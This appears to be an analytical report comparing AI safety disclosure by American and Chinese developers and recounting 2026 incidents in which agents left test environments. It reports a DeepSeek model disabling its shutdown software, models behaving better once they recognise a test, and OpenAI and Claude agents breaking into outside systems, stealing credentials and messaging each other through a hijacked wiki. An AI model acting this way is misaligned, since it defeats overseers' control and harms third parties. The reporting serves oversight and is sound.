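The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. But the American companies Anthropic and xAI are two grades apart, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral, a French company, scores lowest, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world.

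Companies' rankings can also change quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both remained American and controlled by their founders, so neither nationality nor ownership can explain the changes.

Small differences in score mean little. If one of four experts grading an area raised a company's grade by a whole letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI would need about six such changes to catch up with Z.ai, so its place below the two Chinese companies is less likely to result from the choice of graders.

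American and Chinese companies' grades differ most in the areas that depend on documents. "Risk assessment" covers the tests that companies report for their main models. All three Chinese companies got an F, which counts as zero when the letters are converted to numbers, while the American companies averaged about 1.8. "Current harms" depends more on how models behave in tests run by others and on the damage they have already done. The American average there is about 1.5 and the Chinese average about 1.4, and Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI.

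This doesn't prove that Chinese models are nearly as safe as American ones. The current-harms grade also covers watermarks, privacy and military work, and the experts marked companies down for lawsuits and scandals. American companies face more lawsuits and a freer press, so more of their failures come to light. Still, the overall scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from paperwork.

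The institute itself campaigns for strong action against the risks of advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

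The institute's views probably lower every company's grades, which wouldn't by itself create a gap between the two countries, but a preference for published plans could. The institute tried to allow for this by giving the seven experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Even so, the institute told all three Chinese companies that leaving the gravest risks to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

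### Promises that depend on rivals

The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic now says it will consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival is less careful. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

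In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing down, provided that well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The institute points out that neither company defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A conditional promise can still have value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that can see each other stop will both eventually stop. But the companies have not built a way to check on one another.

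Few Chinese companies have made a promise of this kind. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, but the commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 set no thresholds at which a company would stop. Counting broken promises would therefore make the most cautious signatories look worse than companies that had promised nothing.

### What a safety report contains

The institute also compared what each company had published about its main model. The table gives the institute's findings on two dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons and help with hacking.

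| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Useful enough to need strong safeguards, but below the threshold for designing new weapons | About as capable as the previous model |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High" capability, below "Critical" | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the company's alert threshold | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
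| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Moderate risk |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test scores, but no risk level | Test scores, but no risk level |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | One capability score, not a risk assessment |
| DeepSeek V4 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Nothing found | Nothing found |

There are published results on both dangers for all five American models, even xAI's, but no published risk assessment on either for any of the three Chinese models. Eight models are a small sample, but the comparison is fairer than most because it covers one leading model from each company.

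A good report lets readers follow the company's reasoning. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 several sets of biology questions, including 350 on troubleshooting virology experiments, and compared some of the results with PhD scientists' scores. It decided that the model fell short of the "Critical" level. Anthropic asked nine biologists and two chemists to try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. They found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches, and too confident that its suggested steps would work.

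Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find flaws in real software. It presented the score as a measure of the model's ability. The same skill could help an attacker, but Z.ai did not discuss what the score meant for safety or what score would be too high.

The American reports have serious gaps too. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models solve nearly all the puzzles developers use to test hacking skills, so these tests can no longer show how much more dangerous a model has become. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Almost no company let independent reviewers examine its evaluations, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

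### Counting models and agents

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at far more releases than the institute did. Its count, published in October 2026, covers 857 Chinese models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of these models, but only 9, about 1 per cent of the 857, had one by the day of release, according to China Economic Review, which summarised a Reuters story. The results for the other 22 were published after the models were released.

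The count covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show that they publish less than American ones. A comparison would require the same count for OpenAI, Google, Meta and other American developers, using the same definitions of a release and a safety result.

Those rules strongly affect the percentages. A company that publishes a thorough safety report on one large model would score 100 per cent if it released only that model, but 5 per cent if it also released 19 smaller or specialised versions without reports of their own. Chinese developers release many open-weight models in several sizes, which would tend to lower their percentage. The count also starts in 2021, before it was usual anywhere to publish tests for dangerous capabilities. The finding that only 9 models had results by launch is still worrying, because the share might be low even if only flagship models were counted.

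*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers several countries. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, drawn from public documents available by the end of 2025. The researchers then gave the agents' developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if nationality made no difference, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that at most one of the five Chinese agents would be among the 15 of 30 with a framework.

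The one Chinese agent with a framework came from Z.ai, yet the Future of Life Institute says that Z.ai has never published a safety framework. The two studies probably differ because they define a framework differently. Staufer and colleagues counted broad statements of principle, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, while the institute looked for a plan that deals with the most dangerous capabilities. The Chinese total therefore depends on which definition is used.

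Developers in every country published little safety information about most of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and found evidence of outside testing for only three, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information on all eight safety topics they checked. Moonshot's agent and Manus, which was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs but incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had information on one topic each.

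### What outside testers found

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems, and several Chinese organisations now do it. CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still up to date. He concluded that CAICT's was "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", partly because an industry alliance helps it recruit companies. The 2026 round includes a test of how independently AI can write code.

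The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* reports that the laboratory's results and the dangers it chose to test were similar to those of Western researchers. The laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. In November 2025 Concordia began publishing its own regular tests, starting with 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. These cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Because the same tester puts the same questions to models from different countries, such tests can support comparisons that company reports cannot.

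A smaller Beijing group, Fangcun AI, published a critical report on DeepSeek in October 2026. It ran 34 tests on agents powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, the most used model on one large developer platform in the week after its release. The model did better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The figure fell to 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

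Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. AsiaOne calls it unusual for a Chinese group to publicly assess a Chinese model. The report shows that a private group in Beijing could publish embarrassing results about the country's best-known AI company while the state held shares in it, though one report isn't enough to judge how freely people can criticise Chinese developers.

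The US government has tested Chinese models too. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

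Those gaps are too large to dismiss, though DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. The centre also ran downloaded copies, so the tests excluded any filters on the company's own service. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre's stake in the outcome does not make the results wrong, but they would be more convincing if a group from a third country replicated them.

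### Models that recognise a test

Even honest testing can mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to do this. The problem extends beyond China. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent on a measure of test awareness, the highest of any model tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Clement Neo, whose company ran the tests, said that Western developers such as Anthropic had done far more research on the problem than Chinese developers.

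A simple formula shows how large the error could be:

measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *r* is how often it misbehaves in those tests, and *u* is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a rate of 2 per cent, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use, and a company could publish that figure in good faith.

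This also makes models hard to rank. A second model that recognised no tests and misbehaved 4 per cent of the time would look twice as dangerous as the first, although it would be much safer to use.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Companies can run safety tests without publishing them. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documents didn't mention safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledged that the company might have run some privately. DeepSeek has run undisclosed tests for self-copying and cyberattacks, so a lack of published tests for a model is poor evidence that the company ran none.

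Finding no published test is stronger evidence that a company ran none if it usually publishes its tests. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has tested a model for help with biological weapons. If similar developers publish 90 per cent of such tests, finding no report lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If they publish only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. A missing report is therefore a much stronger warning sign from a company like OpenAI than from one like DeepSeek.

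Developers can also publish results late or in unexpected places. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but published a safety assessment only in September, in the supplementary material to an article in the journal *Nature*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* relies on the same material, and on a disclosure page on the company's website, for information about DeepSeek's training data.

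Researchers who can't read Chinese may miss documents. This probably doesn't explain the result for agents, because Staufer and colleagues had two native speakers check for frameworks available only in Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues still caution that Chinese companies may follow standards without saying so publicly.

Customers also influence what companies publish. Businesses often want proof that software meets standard security rules before they buy it. Only 5 of the 30 agents had no such documents, while 10 had no safety framework, which fewer buyers ask for. American developers sell heavily to large companies and governments abroad, while Chinese customers may be satisfied if a service has passed the official assessment. People who download an open-weight model for free have no contract in which to ask for a safety report.

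Differences in law also affect what developers publish. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, whereas Chinese companies send theirs to regulators. Some American disclosure since January 2026 may therefore reflect legal compliance rather than greater care.

But reporting to the state is a weaker excuse for publishing little about the gravest dangers. The Future of Life Institute, in its summary of Chinese law, found no binding national rule that explicitly covers frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. Chinese regulators probably hold many unpublished results on political content and privacy, but there is much less reason to think they hold any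 on biological weapons.

Published policies can be just as misleading. The institute's experts thought Meta's rules for whistleblowers looked reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, neither of which has published a whistleblowing policy. This may be because employees there had nothing to report or because they were afraid to speak up.

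### What an outsider would need to see

The most useful evidence would come from running the same tests on Chinese and American models, using a tester that the developers neither choose nor pay. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both offered payment to outside testers, which gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with them, though it doesn't make the results false. Concordia's tests are closer to this standard, although Concordia is based in Beijing and also has to stay on good terms with its government.

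The tester would have to announce the full list of tests in advance and publish every result. A dangerous model with an even chance of failing each of ten tests would probably pass about five, and a company that published only those results would appear to have a safe model. Readers would also need to know which version the tester used, because a company can change a model after testing it. Google, for example, changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, though it did describe the changes.

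Anyone can study DeepSeek's open-weight model in depth, while outsiders can usually test Claude or GPT only as far as the company allows. But outsiders can start studying an open-weight model only after its release, when it is too late to recall the copies. To test a model before release, and before a company's own staff start relying on it, independent researchers would need access that neither country's law guarantees them.

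Decisions that cost a company money are harder to fake than policies. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, from the general public. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and also describes a billion-dollar bet on understanding how models work internally. Both release decisions are too recent to show a lasting habit, and a limited release can also build demand for a product. To tell caution from marketing, an outsider would need to see the test results that led to each decision and what the company had said beforehand about how it would respond to such results.

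## AI agents that left test environments in 2026, and who reported them

In the summer of 2026, three American developers admitted that their AI models had got out of test environments, the isolated computer systems used to evaluate them, and broken into other organisations' computers. An American security firm said that a Chinese model had also got out of a test environment but had not attacked anyone. Nobody knows how many similar events stayed hidden, so these cases can't show which country's models are safer. They are better evidence of how such events become public.

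### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July its security team discovered and stopped an intrusion that AI agents had carried out over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and stole login credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

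To reconstruct the attack, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which found this out four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

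| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached any OpenAI data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, and staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare evidence |
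| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 | Hugging Face publishes a long report, and OpenAI adds details to its own statement |

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models had searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI also said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. This is accurate but incomplete, because the team's alert came six days after the break-in and concerned different activity. OpenAI might have traced the stolen credentials without Hugging Face's help, though probably not as quickly.

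OpenAI's first statement also left out that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI disclosed this a week later. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven bullet points, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain more. OpenAI's later technical report was far more detailed, and the company also let METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, review how the agents had behaved.

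An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency services office, which receives reports under the state's AI law, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, which analyses AI law, called it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered any state's reporting law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

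OpenAI appears less open in a separate episode. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to message each other. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI acknowledged this only after Reuters reported it. The company has filed an incident report with the European Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

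### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar events. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

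The earliest attacks took place in April, at least 12 weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In the most serious case, Claude obtained login credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic distinguished its cases from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had forced their way out, whereas Claude had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

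The distinction is reasonable, but facts in Anthropic's own account weaken it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was not. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

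The statement gave dates and described each case. Anthropic admitted that closer monitoring could have caught the problem sooner, promised to release one transcript with some details removed, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. The statement did not mention telling any government.

### Meta confirms a press report

KQED warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers did not mean that their models had never done anything similar. Soon afterwards, on 6 August, The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked an outside system during a test, and Meta confirmed it the same day, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. US Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta (2026) instead dates the company's disclosure to 5 August.

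In a short statement reported by The News, Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, which had also helped to run Anthropic's tests, and said that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that none of the three developers had been watching such tests in real time. Her criticism seems fair, because all three were testing how well their models could hack, and an attack on a real target was one of the more foreseeable ways for a test to go wrong.

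### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese case is different because an American company, Frontier Security, ran the test rather than the developer, Moonshot. Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, with software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 6 August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), the company announced that the model had got outside the test environment. The model had found the answers to the test online, but it did not attack any outside system.

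Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, argued that the model lacked safeguards and told Bloomberg that this made it "a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). The institute called Frontier Security's claims inaccurate and irresponsible. It said that users have to configure its software for their own tests, and that Frontier Security had done so wrongly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Moonshot declined to comment on the test when a Chinese newspaper asked (每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026)).

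Neither side is neutral, since a security company gains publicity from an alarming finding and the institute was defending its own software. Their claims are also partly compatible, because the test could have been badly configured and the model could still have taken advantage of the mistake. The incident would then be a milder version of what happened at Anthropic, where the models also had internet access that the testers had not intended.

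Frontier Security had already published the result and Moonshot had no test of its own to disclose, so Moonshot's silence is not evidence of a cover-up. The company had written about the general problem in a technical report on 27 July, warning that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat. It added that agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed its systems in early experiments, so it isolated the agents more strictly.

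### Discovery, delay and consequences

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first made the event public | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic | The Information, by most accounts | Frontier Security, the tester |
| Time from the event to the developer's statement | About 10 days | At least 13 weeks for the earliest attack | Unknown | No statement |
| Outside targets | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations | One organisation | None |
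| What the developer published | Short statement, then a long technical report | Detailed account of each case | Short statement, with more promised | Nothing about this test |

Anthropic was the slowest of the four developers to notice, but the only one to reveal an event that no outsider had already made public. Judging developers by delay alone would be unfair, since Anthropic would have had no delay to report if it had never searched its old tests.

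OpenAI faced the most severe practical consequences. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model, and it accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. In August it also paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). The pause was a response to Astra's hacking ability, which had reached a level OpenAI classed as critical, as well as to the July attack.

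American politicians mostly wrote letters. A group of 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause the development of new models.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, revealed that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). As of 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing'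 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. But the Commission might not be able to impose them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests of this kind, because it exempts some research.

Heavy fines could also discourage searches like Anthropic's. A developer that expects the same penalty whether it reports an incident or gets caught has good reason not to look through its old tests. American aviation deals with this by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. The Commission could get some of the same benefit by being more lenient with companies that find and report incidents themselves.

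*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), notes that public knowledge of the July attack depends on what two companies were willing to disclose. It proposes borrowing another idea from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

### More openness, or more to disclose?

American developers admitted to attacks on outside systems in 2026, and no Chinese developer is known to have made a similar admission. This may be because American companies are more open. Anthropic's review supports this explanation, because the company could probably have kept quiet about attacks that two of its victims had not noticed.

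The other American cases are weaker evidence that developers are open, because the disclosures came partly from victims and reporters who were free to publish. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and called in the police before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and journalists had the Meta story before most of the public heard from the company. A Chinese company that suffered a similar attack might report it only to a regulator, and censors could stop newspapers from covering it. Chinese developers could therefore appear more secretive even if their managers were just as willing to disclose incidents.

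American developers may also have had more to disclose. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the leading American result was 76.2 per cent. On the hardest part, Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, and the best American model completed an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American model.

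These gaps make it less likely that a Chinese model could have done what OpenAI's agents did, but they don't rule out incidents like Anthropic's, in which Claude needed only basic techniques. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access.

Developers that run fewer tests are also likely to find fewer incidents. Anthropic found three in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At the same rate, a developer that had done only 5,000 such runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident. Chinese developers have less computing power and publish few tests of dangerous capabilities, so they may have given their models fewer opportunities to leave a test environment. In that case, a clean record could partly reflect a lack of testing.

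Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, favours the explanation based on capability. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worries American companies, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes these remarks from Reuters and argues that accelerating the race is the wrong answer in either country. Xu has a commercial interest in a faster pace, because Huawei sells the chips that Chinese developers would need for it.

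Xu is probably right that weaker models cause fewer serious incidents, but the lack of Chinese reports is weak evidence that no such incidents occurred in China. If Chinese developers had three, each with a one in five chance of becoming public, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that the public heard of none. Fangcun's finding that a DeepSeek model often disabled shutdown software suggests that Chinese agents already ignore some limits.

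The two explanations will become easier to tell apart as Chinese models improve. If their hacking skills reach the level that American models had in mid-2026, and Chinese developers test them as heavily, similar incidents should follow. A continued lack of reports would then suggest that developers were hiding incidents or not looking for them. A Chinese developer could check sooner by searching its old tests, as Anthropic did, and publishing the number of incidents and the number of runs.

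### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a way to tell each other about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed government talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Thorbecke, writing in October, describes a new "channel" for reporting AI-related incidents as the main safety measure to come out of the leaders' diplomacy. Thorbecke does not specify what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one, or whether it must name the company involved. California's experience suggests that the definition matters a great deal, since the Hugging Face attack alarmed Congress but fell below the state's threshold.

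Even through a well-defined channel, a government can share only what it knows. On 16 July neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried out the attack, so American officials could hardly have known either. If the agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, Beijing might have spent days wondering whether the United States was attacking it. A call from Washington could have helped only after OpenAI had traced the agents and told American officials.

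The governments also have to be willing to use the channel. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on an emergency line, but Beijing declined the call. Thorbecke adds that a channel for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, and she would like companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly. Direct exchange would reach the people who understand the models, but rival developers may be reluctant to describe their failures to each other.

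A more practical obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that neither country has an agency with both the skill to assess an advanced model and the authority to act on the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much of the American government's expertise but can't block a release. China's internet regulator has the power to block one, but Beijing has not clearly put anyone in charge of assessing the most dangerous capabilities. An official who received a warning through the channel might therefore struggle to judge how serious it was or to order a company to respond.

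Chinese and American diplomats discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because they relied on general diplomats instead of institutions with expertise in AI and authority over it. It also noted in July 2026 that Beijing had announced the new talks as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington had not issued a matching statement.
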